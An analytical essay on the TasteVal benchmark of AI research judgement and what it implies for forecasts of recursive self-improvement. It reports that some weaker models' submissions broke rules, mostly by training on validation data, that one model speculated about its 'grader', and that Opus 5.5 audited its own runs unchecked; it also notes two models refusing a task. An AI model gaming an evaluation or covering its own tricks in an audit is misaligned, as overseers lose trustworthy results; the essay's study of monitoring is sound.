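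The pool holds 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese but only 12 million of Zulu, and much of the text is menus, cookie notices and spam. Someone has to decide how strictly to filter the pages, how often to repeat the Zulu ones and what order to put everything in. Many different choices are reasonable, and finding the best one requires training models and comparing them.

The AI model under test plays a role called the Researcher. It reads the task and the sample data, can search the web, and describes an experiment in words. In the paper's example, the Researcher starts with a baseline that gives each language an equal share of about 55.5 million tokens, which means repeating the Zulu text four or five times. The data is unfiltered and the training settings stay at their defaults. Later ideas are judged against the baseline's score.

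A monitoring model first checks this description and rejects it if it contains code, leaves research decisions open or would reveal the hidden test data. The experiment then goes to the Coder, which is always Claude Opus 4.8 running inside Claude Code. The Coder writes the program, trains the small model, scores it and writes a report. Its instructions forbid it to try its own variations, suggest next steps or draw conclusions, and a second monitor checks the report for violations.

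The Researcher never sees the code. It reads the report, decides what the result means and describes the next experiment. While an experiment is running, it can watch the training curves, cancel the run or ask about its progress. Another copy of Opus 4.8, called the Liaison, answers these questions from the Coder's log.

All the experiments run on one Nvidia H100, a high-end AI chip. A run ends after 40 hours of chip use or 120 hours of elapsed time, whichever comes first. Only 1.3% of the models' runs reached the 120-hour limit. The Researcher's thinking does not count towards the 40 hours, so a model can reason at length between experiments.

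The Coder scores each submission twice, once on validation data that the Researcher can see and once on test data that it can't. The Researcher marks one submission as official, and that submission's test score becomes the result of the run. Tuning a solution only to quirks of the validation data would therefore help little.

Dividing the work could handicap models that think best while programming, so Jaffe and Sherburn had Opus 4.8 do both jobs as a check. It scored 0.80 on their main measure, compared with 0.84 when the work was divided, a difference well within the margin of error.

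### The tasks, the experts and the checks for cheating

The eight tasks involve text and images, and include selecting pre-training data, pre-training and fine-tuning language models, modelling human preferences and making models resist adversarial prompts (inputs written to make them misbehave). The developers spent an average of about 30 hours on each task. They required that no solution exist online, that the best possible score be far above what experts reach, and that an expert be able to make real progress within the budget. Keeping the tasks secret stops future models from training on them, but it also stops outsiders from judging how closely the tasks resemble the work at a frontier company.

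The developers recruited 24 people with research experience in their task's field, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Nvidia, Microsoft Research and the University of Oxford. Before starting, each spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading the relevant literature. They used the same Coder and chip under the same limits, and they could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The Coder was not told whether it was working for a person or a model.

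At least two experts attempted each task, three on average, and the best attempt is the expert baseline. Each AI model made six runs per task, and its score is the average of those runs. This favours the experts, because a model whose average score equals the baseline has matched the best of about three people.

The arrangement may also have disadvantaged the experts, because they were less used to it. The monitor rejected an average of 5.6 of each expert's proposed experiments but only about 0.5 of those from Claude Opus 5.5. Three-quarters of the rejections of experts' proposals were for missing details. These rejections probably did little harm, because they used no chip time and became much rarer as the experts gained practice.

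To catch cheating, the developers had an agent based on Opus 5.5 check the transcripts and logs of every run. They reviewed each submission it flagged and threw out the ones that broke the rules. A third of the invalid submissions involved training on the validation data. Up to 10% of a weaker model's runs had an official submission that broke the rules, but the agent flagged none from Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra or Opus 5.0 at its highest setting. In about half of the Fable 5.1 runs that the developers examined, the model speculated about a "grader", and it tended to interpret unclear rules strictly to avoid disqualification.

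The audit has a gap because Opus 5.5 audited its own runs along with all the others, and people rechecked only the submissions it had flagged. If it had overlooked a trick that it also used, the trick would have counted as good research.

### How the two multipliers work

TasteVal's main measure is the compute multiplier, which is the computing time an expert needs to reach a given score divided by the computing time the model needs to reach the same score.

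Two runs rarely end with the same score, so the comparison uses the final score of the weaker one. Suppose the best expert uses all 40 hours of computing time, and the model passes the expert's final score after 20. The multiplier is 40 ÷ 20 = 2. If the model is the weaker one, and the expert had already reached the model's final 40-hour score after 10 hours, the multiplier is 10 ÷ 40 = 0.25.

A multiplier of 2 means reaching the same result in half the time on the same chip. This isn't equivalent to needing half as many chips, because experiments run one after another yield more information than the same number run at once.

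The study combines each model's runs into one number by taking geometric means, first over the six runs at a task and then over the tasks. A model with multipliers of 8 on one task and 0.5 on another would score 2, the square root of 8 × 0.5. With this method, being twice as fast and being half as fast cancel out.

The other measure, the performance multiplier, ignores time and looks only at the final result:

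(model's result − naive result) ÷ (expert's result − naive result)

The naive result comes from a deliberately poor solution the developers made for each task. A model that does no better gets 0, and one that equals the best expert gets 1. On a task like the one with nine languages, where a lower error is better, the naive solution might have an error of 5.0, the expert 4.0 and the model 3.9. The model then gets (3.9 − 5.0) ÷ (4.0 − 5.0) = 1.1, so its improvement was 10% larger than the expert's. For this measure the study takes the ordinary average of the runs on each task, counting any run worse than the naive solution as 0, and then the geometric mean across tasks. A task on which no run beats the naive solution counts as 0.01, since a single zero would make the geometric mean zero.

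#### Putting older models on the human scale

Comparing times works only between runs of roughly similar quality. All runs that end below the expert's first submission on a task get the same multiplier, no matter how far below they are. Once a model has passed the expert's best score, further improvement doesn't affect the result.

Jaffe and Sherburn therefore use three yardsticks: GPT-4, the human experts and Claude Opus 5.0. They compare each model with the yardstick closest to it in release date, giving the experts the same date as Opus 4.8. They then convert the result into human units using models that can be measured against two neighbouring yardsticks.

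Suppose one of these in-between models has a multiplier of 2 against GPT-4 and 0.1 against the experts. The experts are then 2 ÷ 0.1 = 20 times as efficient as GPT-4. An old model with a multiplier of 1.5 against GPT-4 would have 1.5 ÷ 20 = 0.075 against the experts. Because the ratio between two yardsticks differed by up to a factor of nine from task to task, the study calculates this ratio separately for each task, averaging over all the models that can link the two.

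The top of the scale works the same way, so the headline figure for Opus 5.5 comes from a comparison with Opus 5.0, which the study then converts, rather than from a direct comparison with people. The conversion assumes that the ratio between two measures is the same at every score.

### What the models achieved

The study covers 20 models released between 2023 and 2026, nearly all at their highest reasoning setting. These are some of the results, with 95% intervals in brackets:

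| Researcher | Compute multiplier | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 (0.06–0.55) |
| o1 | 0.07 (0.03–0.14) | 0.22 (0.06–0.48) |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 (0.22–0.73) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.12 (0.05–0.24) | 0.37 (0.11–0.79) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 (0.39–0.98) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 (0.80–1.37) |
| Best human expert | 1 | 1 |
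| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 (0.91–1.35) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 (0.94–1.32) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 (0.91–1.29) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 (1.01–1.31) |

Opus 5.5 needed less than half the experts' computing time. An average run with it cost $282, including the chip and all the helper models, while an expert's run cost about thirty times as much, at $9,123, mostly in salary. A company that cared only about money could run Opus 5.5 many times and keep the best result, so the multiplier may understate how useful the model is.

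The compute multiplier of the best models has doubled about every 3.0 months since December 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.7 to 5.0 months. Before that it doubled every 14.0 months.

Recent models also use their time better. After 30 hours, 43% of Fable 5.1's runs were still improving on the hidden test, compared with 21% of GPT-5's. Older models such as o1 often improved little on their first valid solution and spent the remaining hours adjusting its settings.

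People were still better at judging whether a result was real. The strongest experts first repeated the same training run to measure how much the score varied, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run. It also tended to put several training runs into one experiment, while people usually changed one thing at a time. Experts proposed about 49 experiments per TasteVal run, and the four best models proposed between 22 and 25.

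#### Almost everything came from the existing literature

Clark introduced TasteVal by writing that AI systems are developing more of the "creative intuitions" that researchers associate with good taste. Jaffe and Sherburn looked for originality directly and found little. They had Fable 5.0 search the literature and classify 540 official submissions, 30 from each of 18 models. A submission was "tuned" if it followed a known recipe, "composed" if it combined known parts in a new way, "modified" if it changed the structure of at least one part, and "invented" if it contained a part that did not exist in the literature.

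None of the 540 experiments was classed as invented, and neither was any of about 1,600 more from the most successful tenth of runs. Better runs did contain more new combinations, and modified parts, which were rare in every earlier model, became more common with GPT-5.6 Sol. The human experts' submissions included no inventions either; 20% were tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified.

The last figure shows that TasteVal requires little invention. Forty hours on one chip is enough to combine known methods well but perhaps not to develop a new one. The results are good evidence that AI can choose sensible experiments on a defined problem, but weak evidence about creativity, the lack of which made Clark cautious in May.

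#### When the score is hidden

Most research problems have no reliable score. For four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn made "messy" versions in which the Researcher was told that a hidden score existed but not how it was calculated. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. Both models nearly always built their own test. Opus 5.0 often used public data that matched its guess about the hidden test, while Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data, which often predicted the hidden score poorly.

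With only four tasks, neither fall is statistically significant. The multipliers are also relative to experts who could see their scores and would presumably have done worse without them. The fall was similar for an old and a new model, though, so there is no sign that newer models depend less on a visible score.

### Steady final scores and a sudden rise in efficiency

Clark's summary of the study is accurate in what it covers. He gave the three-month doubling time and the multiplier of 2.30 with their intervals, and mentioned that progress had been much slower before the end of 2025. He also said that TasteVal covers only the experimental part of research taste. Hall and Myers were less careful. They described the result as a doubling of AI's ability to "self-direct research", but models tested on TasteVal never choose their own problems.

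Clark left out the trend in the final scores. By this measure, AI's research judgement improved at about the same rate from 2023 to 2026. A single trend fits the performance multiplier over the whole period, with a doubling time of 14.6 months (95% interval 8.4 to 29.8) and no significant change of pace in December 2025 or at any other time.

Both trends come from the same runs. From GPT-5.2 to Opus 5.5, the compute multiplier rose about eightfold, from 0.28 to 2.30, while the performance multiplier rose only 63%, from 0.70 to 1.14.

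Diminishing returns can explain how both are true. A researcher usually makes large gains in the first few hours and small ones at the end, so the last few points take most of the computing time. In the next table, which is an invented example, the first two columns show an expert's progress during a run, and the third shows the compute multiplier of a model that needs all 40 hours to reach the same score.

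| Expert's computing time | Expert's score at that time | Multiplier of a model that ends with this score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 0.70 | 0.125 |
| 10 hours | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| 20 hours | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| 40 hours | 1.00 | 1 |

Suppose the final scores of new models rise by a steady 0.05 a month, starting at 0.70. The multiplier takes three months to double for the first time, as the score climbs to 0.85, then two months to double again and one month to double a third time. The doublings get faster even though the scores rise at a constant rate, because the models have reached the part of the expert's curve where a small gain in score corresponds to a lot of computing time.

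The same thing happens above the expert's level. If a model's curve is nearly flat when it passes the expert's final score, a slightly better model may pass that score many hours sooner and still finish only a little higher.

Jaffe and Sherburn report both trends without offering this explanation, but one of their checks fits it. They recalculated the results as if the runs had ended earlier, when progress was still quick. The doubling time of the final scores shortened from 14.6 months using the full 40 hours to 10.5 months using only the first five, while the doubling time of the compute multiplier lengthened. The two trends moved closer together, as they should if the flat end of the curve separates them. Most of these shifts were within the margin of error.

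Another of their experiments showed gradual progress. They asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from the main runs, given a description of each experiment and the results of earlier ones. A researcher who can do this well can skip experiments whose outcome is obvious. Models' prediction error has fallen fairly smoothly since GPT-4 Turbo. Their accuracy is now about halfway between what they would get by repeating the previous score and the best that random variation allows. On the current trend, they would close 90% of that gap in about 2030.

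It is also possible that growth in the final scores sped up, but too little for the test to detect. The most likely date for a break in their trend was 11 December 2025, the same as for the compute multiplier, and a break that large would appear by chance about 12% of the time. A rough calculation from the end points suggests a small change at most. Final scores doubled about every 18 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and about every 14 months or slightly faster between GPT-5.2 and Opus 5.5.

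Neither measure is right for every purpose. For a company short of chips, an eightfold rise in computing efficiency is a real gain even if it comes from the shape of the curve. But the compute multiplier, the only measure Clark's readers saw, suggests on its own that something in the models changed abruptly last winter. The final scores are just as consistent with three years of steady improvement that happened to reach expert level in 2026.

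### Few tasks, few experts and a short trend

The 95% interval for Opus 5.5, from 1.15 to 4.37, is wide mainly because there are so few tasks. A model's multipliers on different tasks often differ by factors of ten or more, so the overall multiplier depends heavily on which tasks are included. Jaffe and Sherburn calculated the interval by drawing tasks at random from their set, with repeats allowed, then drawing runs within each task and recalculating the multiplier. They did this 1,000 times and took the range of the middle 95% of the results.

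Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused to do one of the eight tasks, which leaves seven for each. If a model's multiplier on one of seven tasks were 100 times too high, the geometric mean would nearly double, since the seventh root of 100 is about 1.9. Scoring every model on the same seven tasks gave Opus 5.5 a result of 2.25, which is hardly different from its original result.

Opus 5.5 is also the only model in the table whose interval for computing time is entirely above 1. GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.0 probably beat the experts too, but their intervals include values below 1, which would mean the experts did better. The highest of many uncertain scores is usually a little too high by chance, so the true figure for Opus 5.5 is more likely to be below 2.3 than above it.

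The interval does not account for luck in recruiting the experts, because the random draws vary the tasks and the models' runs but always use the same best attempts by people. Human performance varied a great deal, and with two or three attempts per task, adding or removing one exceptional person could change the baseline considerably. This mostly affects how the models compare with people, because a stronger expert would lower all their multipliers together. It should have much less effect on how fast the multipliers are growing.

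#### Finding the break

Jaffe and Sherburn used a standard method, the Chow test, to find when the pace changed. For each model release date with at least three models on either side, they fitted one straight line to the earlier models and another to the later ones, then measured how much better the two lines fitted than a single line. (The multipliers are on a logarithmic scale, on which a constant doubling time is a straight line.) The improvement was greatest at 11 December 2025, when GPT-5.2 came out.

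The single line explained 82% of the variation and the two lines explained 96%. Picking the best of many dates will make almost any noisy series look as if it has a break, so they repeated the search on 3,000 artificial series with the same amount of noise but no break. Fewer than one in 1,000 of these showed as large an improvement as the real data.

The break is therefore fairly well established, but its date is uncertain. Repeating the analysis on the randomly drawn tasks and runs put the break at GPT-5.2 only 48% of the time. Another 20% of the time it fell on GPT-5.4, and most of the rest were close by. The interval of 1.7 to 5.0 months for the doubling time accounts for this uncertainty.

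The slope before the break is based on only six models, and its interval runs from 6.6 to 54 months. The new slope is based on eleven models, six from Anthropic and five from OpenAI, which span about three doublings in at most ten months. The study leaves three models from Chinese companies out of both lines because they were not at the frontier when they were released.

Other ways of doing the calculation gave similar answers. Comparing every model directly with the experts, forcing the two lines to meet and changing which models serve as links all put the typical doubling time between 2.5 and 3.0 months. Leaving out the two newest models also gave 3.0 months, but only 82% of the random draws then showed a break, compared with at least 91% in every other variation. The evidence for a sudden rise in efficiency therefore depends partly on the latest releases.

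Some of that rise may come from longer thinking, which doesn't count towards the budget. Opus 5.0 had a multiplier of 0.58 at its low reasoning setting, 0.97 at medium and 1.29 at its highest. In another test, on six of the tasks, the developers made it produce at least 200,000 tokens between experiments unless the current experiment finished first. It began to predict results and to state when it would abandon an experiment. Its efficiency rose by a further 38%, equal to 1.4 months of progress on the new trend. That gain was not statistically significant, and the total cost rose by 53%.

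Extrapolating the trend makes the margin of error very large. A doubling time of 3.0 months would make models 16 times as efficient after a year. But the data are also compatible with a doubling time of 5.0 months, which would make them about 5 times as efficient, or 1.7 months, which would make them more than 100 times as efficient.

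## Whether better research judgement brings full self-improvement closer

Clark summarised the TasteVal item in issue 476 in one line: "The better their taste, the higher the chance of recursive self-improvement". This is hard to dispute as a general rule, because an AI system that chose experiments badly could not replace the people who choose them well. But it supports a forecast of 2027 only if TasteVal measures the creativity that Clark found missing in May, or if better judgement about experiments can speed up AI R&D enough to matter without that creativity.

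### Good judgement without new ideas

Jaffe and Sherburn attribute the progress on their benchmark mainly to "shallow and moderate optimization", not to creativity. By this they mean that models have become better at tuning settings and at adapting known methods when the adaptation is only moderately hard. The better runs stood out for combining existing methods well, which is valuable but isn't the originality Clark was looking for in May. None of the strongest submissions borrowed a technique from another field in a non-obvious way. Jaffe and Sherburn warn that progress may slow if further gains require deeper work.

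Clark could answer that AI needs new ideas less than he thought. The human experts invented nothing on these tasks either, and Opus 5.5 still beat them. In May he had argued that most AI progress is methodical, and that an uncreative AI could probably improve itself, only more slowly. If a model can match an expert's result in less than half the computing time using only known methods, as TasteVal's results suggest, the methodical route is faster than he had reason to believe then. This is a better argument for an earlier date than the one he gave, because it doesn't rely on creativity, which the results show little of.

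### Choosing the problem

Someone who sets out to build a better model must first choose a research problem. They might use the next month's computing for cleaner data, a different design or better rewards for reinforcement learning. In TasteVal the developers have already made that choice, and at Mirendil the one remaining researcher made it.

Choosing research problems is a narrower task in self-improvement than in science as a whole, because the goal is fixed and a model could try a small version of each option before committing to one. Good judgement about experiments would therefore also help a model choose problems, at least where small trials are informative.

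Anthropic published a test of a related skill six weeks before Clark's forecast, though his October item doesn't mention it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well models judge proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals answering 45 questions, such as why defences that do well in testing fail against new attacks. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four people scored each proposal, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

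The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, a researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart and was strongly confident in both scores. A model succeeds if it picks the proposal that researcher preferred. Colleagues who had not taken part in the researcher's discussions would have made the same choice an estimated 77% of the time. The models scored from about 41% to 60%, with Claude Fable 5 highest, and guessing would give 50%. Each score has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so most of the models did no better than chance, including Opus 5, which had beaten the best human experts on TasteVal.

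Some of the gap seems to come from a bias that is probably easier to train away than a real lack of judgement. When both proposals in a pair answered the same question, models tended to favour the one that answered it more directly, although they were instructed not to. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall score of 60% therefore implies that it got only about a quarter of the 18 same-question pairs right, which is much worse than guessing. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, accuracy on the same-question pairs rose by 17 percentage points.

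#### Why the two tests can disagree

A model can do well on TasteVal and badly on TASTE because only TasteVal lets it learn from its mistakes. A poor guess on TasteVal uses an hour or two of computing but informs the next one. On TASTE, the model judges a proposal that nobody has carried out, so skill at recovering from a bad start doesn't help.

The tests also differ in what makes an answer right. In TasteVal, the trained model's score determines the right answer, even if every expert would have predicted otherwise. In TASTE, disagreeing with the expert always counts as an error, though experts agreed with each other only 53% of the time before any discussion or filtering. About a fifth of the disagreements that came up in discussion were over how to weigh a proposal's importance, practicality and novelty, which no experiment can settle. Nearly a quarter arose because the researchers made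 different predictions, such as how widely a technique would work, which an experiment could settle and might show that the model was right.

A rough calculation suggests that random mistakes by the experts explain little of the gap between them and the models. Suppose each expert independently picks the better proposal with the same probability. For two of them to agree 77% of the time, each must be right about 87% of the time, since 0.87² + 0.13² is about 0.77. A perfect judge would then score 87% on TASTE, and a model that scored 60% would be right about 64% of the time. Shared mistakes could explain more of the gap. If the experts all overrated a fashionable topic, they would agree with each other, and a model with better judgement would lose points for disagreeing with them.

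The published TASTE scores cover only models released by August, so they don't include Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra. A newer test of choosing research ideas also found that models did worse than people. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. This test also favours conventional ideas, because a good idea that nobody published in 2026 counts as a miss.

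Hall and Myers used a different method, asking models for research questions in political economy, and found the same weakness. Each of these studies has a flaw that could make AI look worse than it is, but the flaws differ, so together the studies are reasonable evidence that AI chooses problems less well than it designs experiments. If "full RSI" means that no step needs a person, AI has to be good at both.

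### Judgement as a substitute for chips

Forecasters care about research taste because they expect computing power, rather than labour, to limit AI research. *TastyBench* (Mahajan and colleagues, 2025), an early attempt to measure taste, explains that a model learns more from the same amount of computing power if it picks the right experiment.

Suppose a company has enough chips to run 1,000 experiments a month, and AI already writes the code for them almost instantly. Having ten times as many coding agents would not let the company run more experiments. But a better researcher who could make the same progress with 500 experiments would leave enough computing power for 500 others. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore treat doubling a researcher's experimental taste as equivalent to doubling the computing power available for experiments.

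This is also a partial answer to Nesov, who argued that more AI researchers would still need chips to test their ideas. A backlog of untested ideas matters less if the researchers can tell which ones aren't worth testing.

### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) puts research judgement at the centre of a forecast. The forecasting group also published *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about AI taking over its own development. The model calculates how fast a leading AI company would progress, given its chips, its staff and the help it gets from its own AI systems. Many of the inputs are educated guesses, so the group runs thousands of simulations, each with slightly different values.

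The first of the simulated company's three stages ends with an Automated Coder, an AI system that can replace all the company's programmers. The original version of the model dated this by extrapolating METR's time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave more weight to how much AI speeds up programmers' work. In a simple version of the calculation, Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast in August 2026 and would make them 20 times as fast when the Automated Coder arrives. He assumed that the gain (the speed multiple minus one) doubles every five months. Going from a gain of 1 to a gain of 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028.

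In the second stage, chips are the main constraint, so progress depends heavily on how quickly AI gets better at choosing and interpreting experiments. This stage ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher, which matches the best human researcher's taste and makes all human researchers unnecessary. This is the model's closest milestone to Clark's "full RSI".

From then on, AI does all the research. Good ideas become harder to find, so each improvement takes more research effort, but AI's research taste also keeps improving, so each experiment yields more. If taste improves fast enough, each doubling in the speed of AI R&D takes less time than the one before, even without more chips or better coding. The group calls this a taste-only singularity.

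Suppose the first doubling takes six months. If each later doubling takes 70% as long as the one before, five take about 17 months. If each takes 20% longer than the one before, five take about 45 months. The second case was the group's median estimate in December 2025, when the doublings sped up in 38% of simulations. Without a taste-only singularity, AI can still keep improving, but its progress depends more on the company getting more chips.

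The third stage passes through artificial superintelligence. The group defines this as AI whose lead over the best people is twice as large as the best people's lead over the median professional, at virtually all intellectual tasks.

### From 51% to 88%

Jaffe and Sherburn changed one input to this model, how fast taste improves as AI becomes more capable in general. They measured general capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. In August, the AI Futures Project estimated that leading models were gaining about 15 points a year on this index. Under the settings Kokotajlo chose that month, taste doubles about every 8 points, or about every six months at that pace. On TasteVal, taste has doubled every 4.6 points since December 2025, which at the same pace takes just under four months.

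| | Kokotajlo's August settings | With the TasteVal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Chance of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |
| Median date of superintelligence | 2030.5 (mid-2030) | 2028.9 (late November 2028) |

Jaffe and Sherburn call these results naive extrapolations, not forecasts. The new rate used as input is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 3.1 to 8.8 points. That range includes the 8 points Kokotajlo was already using, so the data are compatible with no change to his forecast. The calculation also assumes that taste improves as quickly in frontier research as it does on TasteVal, and that the fast rate will continue for years, although a doubling took 15.7 points before December 2025.

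The most doubtful assumption in the calculation is that AI is improving at choosing problems, which TasteVal leaves out, as fast as it is at designing experiments. If choosing problems made up half of research taste and weren't improving at all, taste as a whole would double only every 9.2 points. That is slower than Kokotajlo had assumed, so the substitution would lower the chance of a taste-only singularity. The low scores on TASTE don't prove that progress is that slow, but they are a reason not to assume that both skills are improving equally fast.

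TasteVal isn't fully independent of the model either. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead supported its design and had seen early results by August. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, those results led Lifland to raise his estimate of how fast taste improves. Kokotajlo kept his because it was already higher.

#### A date for a different event

The late-2028 date is for superintelligence, which is far beyond what Clark predicted. An AI system wouldn't need to be better than the best people at medicine or law to build a better successor, or to lead them by twice the gap between them and the median professional. The 88% concerns a taste-only singularity, which can begin only once AI has taken over AI R&D, so it applies to what happens after Clark's forecast comes true and isn't a probability for the forecast itself.

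With the same August settings, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029, about a year and a half before the model's median date for superintelligence. Jaffe and Sherburn did not report a new date for the Superhuman AI Researcher. It has to come before superintelligence, so its median date with the TasteVal rate can be no later than November 2028, which is consistent with both Clark's old forecast of 2028 and his new one of 2027. The forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows down.

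The August settings are out of date. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecast for the Superhuman AI Researcher to 2027 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, citing METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic is progressing.

Jaffe and Sherburn also used an economic model by Tom Cunningham and colleagues of when AI could keep speeding up software progress by itself. This requires each point on the capabilities index to raise the natural logarithm of research effort by at least 0.154. Cunningham's group estimated an increase of only about 0.09 from reported productivity gains. A doubling of taste every 4.6 points gives 0.151 (ln 2 / 4.6).

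If AI directed every experiment and no research money went to people, progress would sustain itself under most of the parameter values that Cunningham's group considers plausible. If a third of the money still went to human researchers, progress would sustain itself under only about half of those values, and under none of them if experiments took more than about 30% of spending. The optimistic result therefore assumes a laboratory without human researchers, and Clark is trying to forecast when such a laboratory will exist.

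### Extending the trend through 2027

For Clark's forecast, the trend only has to last until the end of 2027. This table extends Opus 5.5's score of 2.3 at four rates: the central estimate, both ends of its 95% interval, and the slower rate from before December 2025.

| Date | Doubling every 1.7 months | Every 3.0 months | Every 5.0 months | Every 14.0 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
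| April 2027 | 27 | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| October 2027 | about 300 | 37 | 12 | 4 |
| End of 2027 | about 1,000 | 74 | 18 | 5 |

Taken literally, a multiplier of 74 means that a model could match the best expert's 40-hour result after 33 minutes of computing. Opus 5.5 proposes about 24 experiments in a 40-hour run, so each takes about 100 minutes on average. If the three-month trend continues, a model would match the expert in the time of one such experiment by about August 2027, and in a third of that time by the end of the year.

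Shorter experiments would help, but a model would increasingly have to predict results correctly before running any experiments. These predictions are improving more gradually, and on the current trend they won't approach the best possible accuracy until about 2030.

#### From one chip to a full training run

TasteVal's tasks are also unusually convenient, because scoring a submission typically takes under ten minutes and the scores contain little random noise. Jaffe and Sherburn gave their tasks an average score of 7.5 out of 16 on METR's list of features that make real work messy, compared with about 3.7 for METR's original time-horizon tasks. But they acknowledge that the missing features, such as having no clear measure of progress, are among the most important in frontier research. When they hid the score, the models' efficiency roughly halved.

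Frontier research also takes place on a much larger scale. Reflection pre-trained Beam on 6,144 processors for four weeks, or about 4.1 million processor-hours, which is 100,000 times the budget of a TasteVal run. No company can try two dozen approaches at that size to see which works best, so companies have to rely on small experiments, whose results don't always hold at larger scale.

*Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) found a similar weakness in December. Yi and Gosai tested 13 frontier models on 45 AI research tasks, scoring each model by how much of the gap it closed between a working solution and the best possible score. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, averaged 29.7%, but no model averaged more than 6.2% on pre-training tasks. The scoring may partly explain the low pre-training results, because the best possible score can be an error of zero, and no model can predict ordinary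 text perfectly.

Amdahl's law applies here too, because better judgement does little to shorten the final training run. Suppose a successor takes six months of experiments and two months of training. Speeding up the experiments by a factor of 2.3 would cut the total from eight months to about 4.6, and a factor of 74 would cut it to just over two. Very fast progress became less likely in the AI Futures Model when Lifland and colleagues added training runs to it in August.

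TasteVal runs its experiments one at a time, whereas companies run many at once, and the effect of this difference is less clear. Jaffe and Sherburn think AI's advantage probably grows faster when experiments run in parallel, so their trend may be too slow. But a July report from Epoch AI argues that limits on running research in parallel could delay a singularity even after AI has taken over R&D. Companies may also not yet be training models specifically for research taste, and progress could speed up if they start.

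Clark's date doesn't depend on the three-month trend continuing. To replace the last human researcher, AI needs judgement as good as that person's, and Opus 5.5 already seems to have it on small, well-defined problems. Even at the old rate of one doubling every 14 months, the best model would be about five times as efficient as the best expert on such problems by the end of 2027. The forecast depends on the same skill extending to full-size training runs and to choosing problems, and a higher score on TasteVal would provide little evidence about either.

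## How Clark's date compares with other measurements and forecasts

TasteVal tests models on small problems, outside the companies that build them. A more direct way to judge Clark's date is to measure, inside one of those companies, whether its models are improving faster than before. METR did this at Clark's employer and published the results on 5 November, 24 days after his forecast.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

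METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines whether progress had sped up and how much of any speed-up came from AI. A team equal to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary on the AI news site Bot Mutiny. The team held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Claude for the work.

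The main measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR, which also considered other evidence, estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

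The 1.9 figure depends a good deal on the method of analysis. METR got between 1.1 and 2.9 with other reasonable choices, and 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR says the 1.4 may be lower because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, or because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress. If the second explanation is right, part of the doubling is measurement error, because an earlier pace that is too low exaggerates the speedup. The apparent speedup also depends on unreleased models. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump, when Mythos appeared, and otherwise no change of pace.

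METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI's help accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, though other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. The 80% is the least certain number in the assessment. If the pace has doubled and 80% of the increase comes from AI, the pace without AI would be about 1.2 times the old one, so AI alone multiplies the pace by roughly 1.7. Progress has sped up before for other reasons. Epoch AI found an acceleration on three of four measures of capability and linked it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

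Readers can't check METR's reasons for the 80%, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and its stated reason was that this evidence could help other developers go faster. METR was free to disclose the redactions, and did. The redacted material includes estimates of progress in algorithms, details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR reported finding no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but the public can't verify that finding.

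The redacted evidence might strengthen the case, but it did not remove METR's doubts. METR wrote that much of this evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations" and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain.

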